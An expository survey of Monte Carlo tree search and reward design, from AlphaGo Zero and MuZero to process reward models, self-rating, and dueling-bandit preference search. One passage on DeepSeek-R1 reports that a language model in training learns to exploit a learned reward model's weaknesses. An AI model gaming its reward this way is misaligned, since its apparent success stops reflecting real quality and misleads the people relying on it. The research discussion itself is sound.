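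Each value in the search is an estimate, but one based on the actual results of 4.9 million games played over three days. After that training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The same network reached 3,055 without search, playing the move it rated most probable.

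### MuZero's learned rules and rescaled values

AlphaGo Zero still needed the rules of Go to work out the position after each move in the tree. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced this simulator with another learned component. Its program, MuZero, turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers and predicts how each action would change that list and what reward it would earn. The tree doesn't mark where a game ends, so the search can continue past the final position, where it relies on the network to keep predicting the same value.

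The search therefore runs entirely on predictions, but real games still supply the training targets. In board games the target for the value is the final result. In Atari video games it is

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

where the $u$ terms are the points actually scored over the next $n = 10$ steps and $\nu_{t+n}$ is the search's own estimate of everything after them.

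Atari scores have no common range, and a score of several thousand would swamp PUCT's bonus. MuZero therefore rescales each average before comparing it, using the lowest and highest averages found anywhere in the tree so far:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

If the averages run from 200 to 1,000, an action worth 600 is rescaled to 0.5. MuZero stores the averages in their original units and rescales them only during selection, so it doesn't mix old and new results on different scales in one average, as the variant described by Joppen and Fürnkranz did. A single extreme value still has a large effect. If the search finds an action worth 9,000, the action worth 600 drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and the one worth 1,000 drops from 1 to 0.09, so the exploration bonus has much more influence on the choice between them.

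MuZero matched the playing strength of AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero to several board games. It also set a record on 57 Atari games. Extra search helped less in Atari than in Go, and performance levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may be the reason.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, proofs written in a formal language such as Lean can provide a reward like the final score in Go. The state is the list of statements still to prove, and an action is the next step of the proof. Lean rejects any invalid step, and the proof is complete when no statements are left. Its check provides ground truth as long as the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

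Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's learning method to Lean. A language model suggests proof steps, a tree search tries them, and the proofs that Lean accepts become training data. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Lean can confirm that a proof step is valid, but not that it is useful. A search could make thousands of valid steps without getting any closer to the goal, so provers also need some estimate of how promising an unfinished proof is. Search methods other than MCTS can use that estimate too. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that researchers have used MCTS to guide proofs in Lean, but that others found best-first search, which needs only the order of the estimates, can be competitive with enough computing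 power.

### Checked answers for language models

Language models usually solve mathematics problems in ordinary prose. A tree search can treat each written step as an action and the solution so far as the state. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls mathematics an ideal testbed for MCTS because a program can check the answers. But the program can do this only when the right answer is already known, as it is for training problems. For a new question, the search needs a scorer trained on checked solutions.

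A scorer that rates individual steps is called a *process reward model*. People can label the steps by hand, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to let the language model finish the solution several times from a given step and check the final answers. If 3 of 8 continuations are right, the step gets a score of 0.375. (Some scorers learn from comparisons instead, including the one in the program LLaMA-Berry.)

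*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) avoids learned scores by searching only during training, when the answers are known. A checker gives +1 to a correct solution and −1 to an incorrect or incomplete one, and the search passes this number back to the steps that led there, with less weight for earlier steps. A wrong answer doesn't lower the score of a step that has already led to a right one, because a good step can still have bad continuations. Unlike ordinary MCTS, the search chooses the next leaf from the whole tree instead of walking down from the root.

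Wu and colleagues used this method to train a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to an average accuracy of 62.95 per cent on mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size at the time. The method used 5.7 times less computing time than simply training for longer.

### Why MCTS did not help DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek had less success with MCTS while developing its reasoning model R1 (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Following AlphaGo's example, the researchers had the language model break its answers into steps and used MCTS, guided by a value model, to search for solutions. They then trained both models on the solutions found and repeated the process.

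Guo and colleagues report two difficulties with applying the search to text. First, a language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a chess player can continue a game. They limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave it stuck with mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its errors directly affect the text, and a model that can evaluate small steps is hard to train. AlphaGo became strong because its value network kept improving, but Guo and colleagues could not reproduce this with text.

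The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of an answer. It is often unclear what counts as one step or whether a step is correct, and a language model in training learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. R1 instead learned from complete answers that simple rules could check.

Guo and colleagues write that MCTS can improve a model's answers when a trained value model is already available, and that the hard part is getting the two models to improve each other. This fits with the success of *DeepSearch*, which got its rewards from a checker and had no value model to train.

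### Does a step scorer make tree search worthwhile?

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares several search methods on 23 mathematics benchmarks, all using the same language model and the same ready-made scorer, a process reward model. The simplest method, *best-of-N*, generates several complete solutions independently and keeps the one with the highest score.

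| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by score of the finished solution | 72.7% |
| Beam search (extends the 4 best unfinished solutions) | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

MCTS and best-of-8 differ by less than the margin of error, but the tree searches generated much more text. At least one of the 8 independent solutions was right in 79.8 per cent of cases, so the language model often produced a correct answer that the scorer did not pick.

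The scores were less reliable for unfinished solutions. They correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Greedy best-first search, which did worst, relies heavily on these early scores, while this version of MCTS used only the scores of finished solutions. The study covers one language model with one scorer, though Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results wherever scorers have the same weaknesses.

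Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report how often such scorers are wrong:

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% |

Most of these scorers accept far too many wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues trace this partly to the training data. In one widely used collection, 73.1 per cent of the steps are correct but only 14.2 per cent of the complete solutions are, because a solution with one mistake can contain many correct steps. A scorer trained on such data learns to give most steps a high score. Agrawal and colleagues reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3 to 47.1 per cent with a training method that presents correct and wrong steps side by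 side.

### Majority vote

These scorers learned from answers that someone could check. Some tasks have no correct answer, such as writing a short story or writing a prompt for open-ended questions, which UPA addresses with comparisons. Other questions have an answer that nobody knows yet. To use ordinary MCTS in either case, a programmer has to get the reward from the model's own output or from a formula.

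For questions with a short answer, one option is to have the model answer many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Solutions that reach that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. This reward measures how consistent the model is, which is useful if its errors are scattered and its correct answers agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority of nine independent answers is then right 73 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right just 27 per cent of the time, so voting reinforces the answer the model already gives more often, whether or not it is correct.

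DeepSeek's results follow this pattern. On AIME 2024, a competition for American high school students, a majority vote over 64 answers raised R1's accuracy from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent. GPT-4o, which is much weaker at mathematics, improved only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote as a reward for training, without a tree search. A language model wrote its own problems and learned to solve them. Its accuracy rose from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on algebra problems. But a comparison run that rewarded only answer format reached 82.6 per cent in multiplication and 55.3 per cent in algebra, so learning the format could account for about two thirds of the gain in algebra.

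A tree search that used this reward would have an extra problem, because the majority answer can change during the search. Early results would then have been scored against a different answer from later ones. The vote also needs answers that a program can match, as Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025) point out in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*. It would not work for story writing, for example, because every story would count as a different answer.

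### Confidence and entropy

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. The average of these probabilities can serve as a reward for any text, including a story. If the four tokens of a phrase have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.7, the reward is 0.85.

Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Have Your Order?*, use this reward in MCTS because they have no correct answers to compare with during the search. Their language model doesn't have to write from left to right. It divides its answer into slots and can fill them in any order, so the search looks for a good order. The value of filling a slot combines the model's confidence in that slot with its average confidence when it fills the remaining slots in a simulation:

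$$V = \lambda \times \text{confidence in this slot} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{average confidence in later slots}$$

In a programming example, the model was most confident about starting with the function's name. In the simulations, its overall confidence was higher if it first filled the slot that marks the text as Python code.

With tree search, accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on a set of programming problems and 4.9 points higher on a set of mathematics problems than for the same kind of model without it. Running more simulations did not reliably improve the results. Instead, the search needed a large exploration constant to keep it from returning to choices the model was already confident about.

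Confidence measures how much probability the model assigns to its own text. Leang and colleagues cite evidence that it correlates with accuracy, but a model can also assign high probability to a familiar mistake. When the checker finds no correct solution during training, *DeepSearch* selects the wrong solution in which the model was most confident. Training on these solutions worked better than training on randomly chosen wrong ones.

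*Entropy* is a related measure that uses the probabilities of all the possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47 bits. Rewarding low entropy therefore favors a more confident model, but the entropy is the same whichever answer has the 0.9.

### A model's rating of its own work

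A programmer can also tell a language model to grade a text from 1 to 10. The reward is the grade the model writes, or the average of the possible grades weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a 7 with probability 0.5, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 9 with probability 0.2, the average is 7.7. This works for any kind of text and looks like an absolute reward on a fixed scale.

The rating measures how good the text looks to the model, which may have the same blind spots as a judge that it had as a writer. For this reason, Chen and colleagues decided against using one copy of a model to supply the answers for another. Both copies are equally likely to make mistakes, so there is no reason to trust one over the other.

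Averaging repeated ratings removes only part of the error. If a model's grades for a story vary between 6 and 8, the average of 50 grades will be quite stable. But if the model always gives an extra point for flowery language, that point will still be in the average.

Zhang and colleagues trained their model to rate its own text. As the model writes each token, a second output predicts how good the finished text will be. The program looks a few tokens ahead along several branches and follows the one with the highest predicted reward. On three sets of general questions, its answers won 79.7 per cent of comparisons with answers the same model gave by always choosing the most probable next token. This is good evidence for a trained rating, but one that comes only from a prompt could be much less reliable.

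### Curiosity and handmade formulas

Curiosity bonuses reward a program for finding something new. In a video game, for example, the program can predict the next screen and receive a reward equal to its prediction error. This helps when the real reward is rare, because the program keeps exploring until it finds one. If the bonus is the only reward, the program is rewarded for novelty whether or not it succeeds at the game. It may then keep watching a screen of random static, because the static never becomes predictable.

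Materzok (2025), in *COS(M+O)S*, uses a more moderate form of curiosity to write stories with MCTS. The surprise of a token with probability $P$ is $S = -\log_2 P$ bits, and each token gets an interest score of

$$I = \exp\left(-\frac{(S-4)^2}{2 \times 0.6^2}\right)$$

A token with a probability of 1 in 16 has a surprise of 4 bits and gets the full score of 1. The score drops to 0.25 at 1 in 8 or 1 in 32, and to almost 0 at 1 in 2 or 1 in 256. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to stories that are neither obvious nor chaotic. The ideal amount of surprise depends on the model that measures it, and was about 10 bits for a much smaller language model.

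A classifier turns the average interest score, measures of coherence and other features into a probability that the story is good. The search uses this probability as its reward once a story is at least half finished, just as a game program might use a handwritten formula when it cuts off a simulation. The classifier learned from good and bad stories, and many of the bad ones came from weaker language models, so it may have partly learned to recognise those models' style. Like the step scorers for mathematics, it was more accurate on texts that were closer to being finished.

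Human readers preferred the stories the program rated highest to the ones it rated lowest in 67 to 77 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o also gave the highest-rated stories better marks than stories the same language model wrote without search. But the experiment produced only 18 stories, and Materzok describes their absolute quality as modest.

### How search magnifies scoring errors

A score that is right nearly all the time can still mislead a search, because the search favors high-scoring candidates, including those whose scores are too high.

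Suppose a fifth of the stories a model writes are good, with a true quality of 7, and the rest are mediocre, with a true quality of 5. The scorer gets all of them right except for one mediocre story in a hundred, to which it gives an 8. A program writes a number of stories and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Stories written | Average score of the chosen story | Its average true quality |
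|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

With ten stories, the program usually finds a good one and rarely comes across an overrated one. With a hundred, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one story is overrated, and if one is, the program picks it. With a thousand, it almost always picks an overrated story, and the result is worse than a story chosen at random. The score keeps rising, so a programmer who can't measure true quality would think the longest search was best.

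MCTS averages scores instead of taking the highest, which helps against errors that differ from one simulation to the next, but not when the scorer makes the same mistake about a whole group of texts. If the scorer overrates flowery stories, for example, a branch full of them gets a high average, so the search sends more simulations there and finds more of them. Scoring every step also gives the search more chances to run into an error than scoring only the finished text.

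Training against a faulty score causes the same problem. Guo and colleagues found that a language model increasingly exploits a learned reward model as training continues, so they limited this training to a few hundred steps for tasks such as writing, where they had no reliable reward.

If a scorer only accepts or rejects answers, its errors set a ceiling on what more candidates can achieve. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is right, and the scorer accepts all of these as well as a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. With enough candidates, the program will always find some that pass, and the chance that the one it picks is right is

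$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, this is 45 per cent, however many answers the program generates. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with a scorer that rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one. With that scorer, accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the program generates more answers.

### When an imperfect score is good enough

In that example, the program would have been right 20 per cent of the time without a scorer, so a scorer that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers more than doubles its accuracy. An accept-or-reject scorer helps whenever it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. If the step scorers in the table above had the same error rates on complete answers, Qwen-PRM-7B would raise the accuracy from 20 to about 26 per cent, and GenPRM-7B would raise it to about 33 per cent even though it rejects nearly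 half of the right answers.

When scores have more than two levels, the scorer must be reliable among the highest-rated candidates, because the program chooses from those. The scorer in the story example was right more than 99 per cent of the time, but its few mistakes were all among the stories it rated highest. It was still very useful for choosing among ten stories, so a short search is safer than a long one when the scorer's errors are unknown.

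AlphaGo Zero could search extensively with imperfect value estimates because the results of real games corrected them. If its network overrated a kind of position, the search steered towards such positions, the program lost games from them, and the next round of training lowered their value. A program that scores stories by its own confidence has no game results to correct its scores, so the same mistake can persist.

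Real rewards during the search also help. Under Shah and colleagues' error bound, at most a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the error in the starting values remains after a long search. They also showed that a program can keep improving by training on these better values and searching again with them. But the reduction in error depends on discounting and on collecting real rewards along the way. If a story gets a single score at the end, without discounting, $\gamma^H$ is 1, and the bound doesn't rule out the scorer's whole error reaching the root.

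## Can a tree search choose moves from comparisons alone?

A judge who can only compare outcomes needs two of them, but an ordinary round of MCTS produces only one. Comparisons also don't provide the average rewards that UCB1 uses to select moves, so the program needs a different selection rule. A suitable one came from research on search engines.

### Dueling bandits

*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) is about how a search engine can learn from its users' clicks. The number of clicks is a poor score for a list of results, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. But the engine can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results the user clicks on. This gives a fairly reliable comparison of the two methods without a score for either.

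They called the resulting problem the dueling bandits problem. In each round the program chooses two options and learns only which one won. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, studies the version with a fixed list of $K$ options, which is the one that fits the moves at a node. Option $i$ beats option $j$ with an unknown probability $p_{ij}$, and $p_{ji} = 1 - p_{ij}$.

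The usual goal is to find the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option more than half the time. There may not be one, since preferences can form a cycle. It can also differ from the option with the highest Borda score, which is the one most likely to beat a random rival. The regret of a duel is the average of the margins by which the Condorcet winner would beat the two chosen options. If it beats them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the margins over ½ are 0.1 and 0.4, and the regret is 0.25. Regret is zero only when both chosen options are the Condorcet winner.

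### Relative UCB

The early algorithms for this problem needed the total number of comparisons to be set in advance. They can't be used in a tree, where nobody knows beforehand how often the search will visit a node. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues removed this requirement in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2014) with an algorithm called relative UCB (RUCB).

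RUCB keeps a *win matrix*, a table in which the entry $w_{ij}$ is the number of times option $i$ has beaten option $j$. From this it calculates an upper bound on the probability that $i$ beats $j$:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Here $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ is the number of duels between the two options, so the first term is the share that $i$ has won. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $\alpha$ is a constant above ½. With $\alpha = 2$, the bonus has the same form as in UCB1. RUCB sets both terms to 1 for two options that have never been compared, and it sets $u_{ii}$ to ½ for an option against itself.

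In each round, the program then picks two options:

1. It lists every option whose upper bound is at least ½ against all the others. These are the possible Condorcet winners, and one of them becomes the champion. (If the list is empty, the program picks a champion at random from all the options.)
2. It picks the champion's hardest rival, which is the option with the highest upper bound *against the champion*.

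Once an option has been the only one on the list, it counts as the favourite until it drops off. While there is a favourite, the program makes it champion half the time and otherwise picks one of the other candidates with equal probability. In the 2013 version of the paper, the program had no such rule and chose the champion at random from all the candidates.

### A duel between three moves

Suppose a node has three moves, A, B and C, and the program has made 40 comparisons with $\alpha = 0.6$. The table shows how many times the move in each row beat the move in each column, with the upper bound in brackets.

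| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – (0.50) | 9 of 16 (0.93) | 13 of 14 (1.33) |
| B | 7 of 16 (0.81) | – (0.50) | 6 of 10 (1.07) |
| C | 1 of 14 (0.47) | 4 of 10 (0.87) | – (0.50) |

C is not a possible Condorcet winner, because its bound against A is below ½. It may still be better than B, but that doesn't matter if A beats both. The candidates are A and B, and each becomes champion with probability ½.

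If A is the champion, its hardest rival in the first column is B, with an upper bound of 0.81. If B is the champion, its hardest rival is A, at 0.93. Either way, the program compares A and B next, which is the most useful comparison at this point. If A wins, its record against B becomes 10 wins out of 17, and B's upper bound against A drops to 0.77.

If C doesn't meet A again, the bonus in C's bound against A grows with $\ln t$ and puts C back on the list in round 73. A is paired with itself only when every rival's bound against A is below ½. If A keeps winning 56 per cent of its duels with B, this takes about 1,100 of those duels.

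Zoghi and colleagues proved that if there is a Condorcet winner, the regret of RUCB after $T$ rounds is of order $K \ln T$. This surprised them because a problem with $K$ options has about $K^2/2$ unknown probabilities, and an algorithm that had to learn all of them would have a regret of order $K^2 \ln T$. RUCB can leave many of them uncertain because it doesn't have to determine which of two losing options is better.

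### Two moves at every node

Joppen and colleagues put RUCB into a tree in 2018. In their preference-based MCTS, every node has its own win matrix and chooses two moves in each round instead of one. A round looks like this, with `W[a][b]` for the number of times move `a` has beaten move `b` at state `s`:

```
function play_round(s):
    if s is a finished game: return s
    a, b = champion and hardest rival at s

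    for each different move m among a and b:
        next = the state after m
        if next is in the tree:
            outcome[m] = play_round(next)
        else:
            add next to the tree
            outcome[m] = last state of a random simulation

    if a and b are the same move: return outcome[a]

    if outcome[a] is better: add 1 to W[a][b]
    if outcome[b] is better: add 1 to W[b][a]
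    if neither is better:    add 1/2 to both

    return the better outcome (a random one if tied)
```

Joppen and colleagues' printed pseudocode swaps the two updates, so a win for the second move increases the first move's entry. This contradicts their definition of $w_{ij}$, and a program that copied the pseudocode would come to favour the losing moves.

Suppose the program selects moves A and B at the root, and both are already in the tree. It then selects A1 and A2 at the node after A, and B1 and B2 at the node after B. None of these four moves has a node yet, so the program runs one simulation from each. The judge compares the outcomes from A1 and A2, then those from B1 and B2, and finally the two winners. If the outcome from A2 wins both its comparisons, the program records a win for A over B at the root and a win for A2 over A1 at the node after A.

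The round works like a knockout tournament, with one comparison per node. Each node passes up an outcome, such as a finished story or the last position of a puzzle, instead of a score, so the judge can compare it again at the node above. The numbers in the win matrix only count wins between two moves at the same node. The program never adds results from different nodes, so it doesn't need a scale shared by the whole tree, but it does need a judge who can compare outcomes from distant branches.

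### Why only the winner moves up

If each node passed both outcomes up, the root of a ten-level tree could get 256 outcomes for each of its two moves in a single round. That round could then outweigh all the earlier ones, even though its results might be unreliable. Passing up one outcome gives every node exactly one comparison per round. Joppen and colleagues also tried passing up a random outcome, or one chosen according to the win matrix, but passing up the preferred outcome worked much better in preliminary experiments.

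This favours moves with variable results, because the better of two outcomes tends to be better than a typical one. Suppose move A leads to a good result in 40 per cent of simulations and a bad one in the rest, while move B always leads to a mediocre result. If single simulations are compared, A beats B 40 per cent of the time. If the node after A passes the better of two simulations up the tree, A wins 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). With the best of four, it wins 87 per cent of the time.

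Whether this is an error depends on where the differences come from. In a puzzle without chance events, one good simulation proves that a good sequence of moves exists, and the player can follow it. Passing the better outcome up the tree is then similar to taking the maximum in minimax search. But if the good results come from lucky dice, the player can't repeat them at will, and the search overrates A. In a game with an opponent, the program would also have to pass up the tree whichever outcome the opponent prefers at the opponent's nodes.

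The side effect also favours moves that the program has already explored. Suppose two moves are equally good, but one has four simulations below it in this round and the other is new and has only one. Each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the older move wins four comparisons in five. The advantage shrinks once the nodes below a move have settled on a single choice, because they then pass the result of one simulation upward instead of the best of several.

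### How fast the rounds grow

The tournament needs much more computation as the tree gets deeper. An ordinary round follows a path of $n$ nodes to one simulation. Joppen and Fürnkranz point out that if the search chooses two different moves at every node, a round covers $2^n - 1$ nodes and $2^{n-1}$ simulations. With ten levels, a round covers 1,023 nodes and 512 simulations, and the judge has to make 511 comparisons. With twenty levels, it covers more than a million nodes.

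This also delays learning at the root. In a tree with five levels and simulations of five moves each, an ordinary round simulates 9 moves in total, while a full preference-based round simulates 110. With a budget of 1,000 moves, the root gets 111 results from ordinary rounds or 9 comparisons from preference-based ones.

Joppen and Fürnkranz also object that the method ignores transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the program doesn't conclude that A is better than C. Ten simulations are enough for a first estimate of each of ten moves, but comparing every pair of them takes 45 pairings. For 200 moves in Go, it takes 19,900. RUCB doesn't have to compare every pair, because it can drop a move that has clearly lost to one other move. But it takes several losses to drop a move, and most nodes in a large tree have few visits.

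The growth slows when the program picks the same move twice at a node. This happens when no rival's upper bound against the champion reaches ½, so the champion, whose bound against itself is exactly ½, is paired with itself. The program then follows only one branch from that node and makes no comparison there. The node's visit count still rises, so the bonuses grow and the program eventually picks a rival again.

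How much this helps depends on how often it happens. If each node splits with probability $q$, independently of the others, a round with $n$ levels has $(1+q)^{n-1}$ simulations on average. For ten levels, this is 512 if every node splits, about 38 if half of them do, and 2.4 if a tenth do. A node with a clear winner can get down to splitting a tenth of the time, but new nodes and nodes with two close moves, like A and B above, keep splitting for a long time. Joppen and colleagues call the exponential growth a main problem of the method, and suggest cutting off branches that can't affect any comparison, much as alpha-beta does in minimax search.

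### A test on the 8-puzzle

Joppen and colleagues tried their method on the 8-puzzle, a 3×3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square, and the goal is a particular arrangement of the tiles. They counted a game as lost if the program did not reach the goal within 100 moves.

Random play rarely solves the puzzle, so they stopped each simulation after a fixed number of moves and rated the position with a formula. The formula adds up how many squares each tile is from its place, counting horizontally and vertically. It adds 2 whenever two tiles are in the right row or column but in the wrong order, because one has to move aside to let the other pass. A lower total is better, and the total never exceeds the number of moves needed to solve the puzzle.

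The baseline program, heuristic MCTS, received this rating as a numerical reward, while preference-based MCTS received only comparisons between ratings. Both had the same budget, between 100 and 5 million simulated moves for each real move, so the preference-based program completed fewer rounds. The researchers tested simulation lengths of 5, 10, 25 and 50 with ten exploration constants, running each combination 100 times.

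With the best settings for each budget, the two programs won about equally often. At 1,000 simulated moves or fewer, both lost most games, but heuristic MCTS did somewhat better. Above that, preference-based MCTS was usually slightly ahead. This lead could easily be chance, since a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 runs. Each result was also the best of 40 combinations of settings, so both programs look better than they would with settings chosen in advance.

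With other settings, the programs differed more. The preference-based program did nearly as well with a setting that ranked just behind the best fifth as with its best one, while heuristic MCTS did much worse and seemed to get stuck in positions that looked good but led nowhere. The preference-based program may be less sensitive to its settings because a win rate always lies between 0 and 1, so the exploration constant doesn't have to match the scale of the formula. But with poor settings and a large budget, the preference-based program improved more slowly, which Joppen and colleagues think may be due to the exponential growth.

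The experiment is good evidence that a tree search can work without the distances between rewards, at least in this puzzle. It is weaker evidence about tasks with no score at all, because the preferences came from a numerical formula. They never contradicted each other, and the program could compute as many as it wanted at almost no cost. A person or a language model asked to judge hundreds of pairs in each round would be slow and would make mistakes. (Joppen and Fürnkranz later tested the method on video games as well.)

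### Turning duels into an ordinary bandit problem

RUCB is designed for duels, but a programmer can also use an ordinary rule such as UCB1. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) shows that this fails if the programmer treats each pair of options as one arm and gives a reward of 1 when the first option wins. The pair with the highest reward is the best option against the worst, so a good bandit rule learns to play the worst option in nearly every round, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

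Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, found three better ways. They assume that each option has a hidden average utility between 0 and 1, and that an option with utility $v$ beats one with utility $u$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + v - u}{2}$$

Their first method, Doubler, divides the rounds into phases, each twice as long as the one before. During a phase, it draws the left option at random from the right options of the previous phase. An ordinary bandit rule chooses the right option and gets a reward of 1 if that option wins and 0 if it loses. If the left options have an average utility of $\bar{u}$, the expected reward for a right option with utility $v$ is $(1 + v - \bar{u})/2$. Since $\bar{u}$ stays fixed during the phase, the expected reward is half the hidden utility plus a constant, so the option with the highest utility also has the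 highest average reward.

Suppose $\bar{u}$ is 0.5 and two options have utilities of 0.8 and 0.2. They win 65 and 35 per cent of their duels, so the gap between them is 0.3 instead of 0.6. UCB1's limit on how often it plays a worse arm grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the program may need about four times as many rounds to tell the two options apart as it would if it observed the utilities. The bandit rule also has to restart in each phase because $\bar{u}$ changes. With UCB1, Doubler's regret bound is of order $(\ln T)^2$ instead of $\ln T$.

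The second method, MultiSBM, gives every option its own bandit rule. The right option of one round becomes the left option of the next, and that option's rule chooses its opponent. Over many rounds, the regret bound is comparable to that of ordinary UCB.

Joppen and Fürnkranz note that MultiSBM can compare each new outcome with the previous one instead of playing two options at a time. In a tree, each node could keep its last outcome, so a round would again need only one path and one simulation. However, each outcome would then appear in two comparisons, while Ailon and colleagues assume that both outcomes in every comparison are new. The stored outcome could also date from when the search had explored less of the tree below the node.

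The third method, Sparring, uses one bandit rule to choose the left option and another to choose the right. The rule whose option wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. In a tree, this would replace the win matrix with two lists of averages. A node with 200 moves would then store 400 entries instead of 40,000, but each round would still need two outcomes per node. Ailon and colleagues ran their methods and two earlier algorithms on 16 problems with six options each, for up to 32,000 rounds. Sparring had the lowest regret on every problem. But they couldn't prove a regret bound for it, because each rule faces an opponent that is also learning, so its rewards change over time.

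Later work has closed some gaps in the theory. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Dueling Bandits*, reduced the regret of a variant of Doubler to order $\ln T$. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) extended the approach to problems that have a Condorcet winner but no hidden utilities. These guarantees apply to a single bandit problem with fixed win probabilities. In a tree, the probabilities change as the search below a node improves, the same difficulty Kocsis and Szepesvári faced with UCT.

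### Competing with an earlier version

A program can also compare every outcome with one from the same opponent. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) does this for tasks such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Its program, GAZ Play-to-Plan, takes turns with an earlier version of itself as each builds a solution to the same problem. The result is +1 if the program's solution is at least as good as its opponent's and −1 if it is worse. The tree search can average these results as it would the results of a board game.

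Earlier programs compared each solution with a fixed score based on past performance. On an unusually hard problem, even a perfect solution could fall short of that score and get −1. Comparing it with an opponent's solution to the same problem avoids this. The program can also compare the two solutions before they are finished, using a neural network that takes both as input and predicts which will end up better.

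Pirnay and colleagues tested the program on planning round trips and scheduling jobs in a workshop. It beat all the single-player versions of the same search method that they selected, even when it ran half as many simulations. Here too the comparisons came from exact numbers, such as the length of the trip. If a human judge replaced those numbers, the program would still need an opponent of about the right strength. If it won every comparison, or lost every one, the results would all be the same and would not help the search choose between moves.

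### Knockouts without backpropagation

Some planners use comparisons only to decide which branches to keep. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches among solution steps written by a language model. At each level of the tree, the program pairs the candidate steps at random, asks the model which of the two is more promising, and drops the loser. It repeats this until only a few are left, then extends those. Candidates that lost earlier can take part again at the next level, in case the model misjudged them.

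This isn't MCTS, because the program runs no simulations and passes no results up the tree, so it avoids the exponential growth. The experiments used GPT-3.5 on 254 multiple-choice arithmetic questions and on 100 puzzles that ask for the number 24 from four given numbers:

| Search method | Arithmetic questions | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57.1% | 34.3% |
| Repeated scores | 57.6% | 40.0% |
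| Scores, earlier candidates return | 58.0% | 39.0% |
| Comparisons | 59.0% | 36.3% |
| Comparisons, earlier candidates return | 61.4% | 40.0% |
| Repeated comparisons, earlier candidates return | 63.0% | 41.0% |

Replacing scores with comparisons, and changing nothing else, improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points on each task, which is within the margin of error for so few questions. In the Game of 24, letting earlier candidates back into consideration helped more than switching to comparisons. Asking for each score several times worked as well as making each comparison once and letting earlier candidates return.

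Other recent programs use comparisons but convert them into numbers. *LLaMA-Berry* (2024) calculates the rewards for an MCTS from predicted preferences between solutions, and *Duel-Evolve* (2026) estimates a hidden utility for each candidate from a language model's own comparisons. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) shows a language model several competing paths together but still requires a value between −1 and 1.

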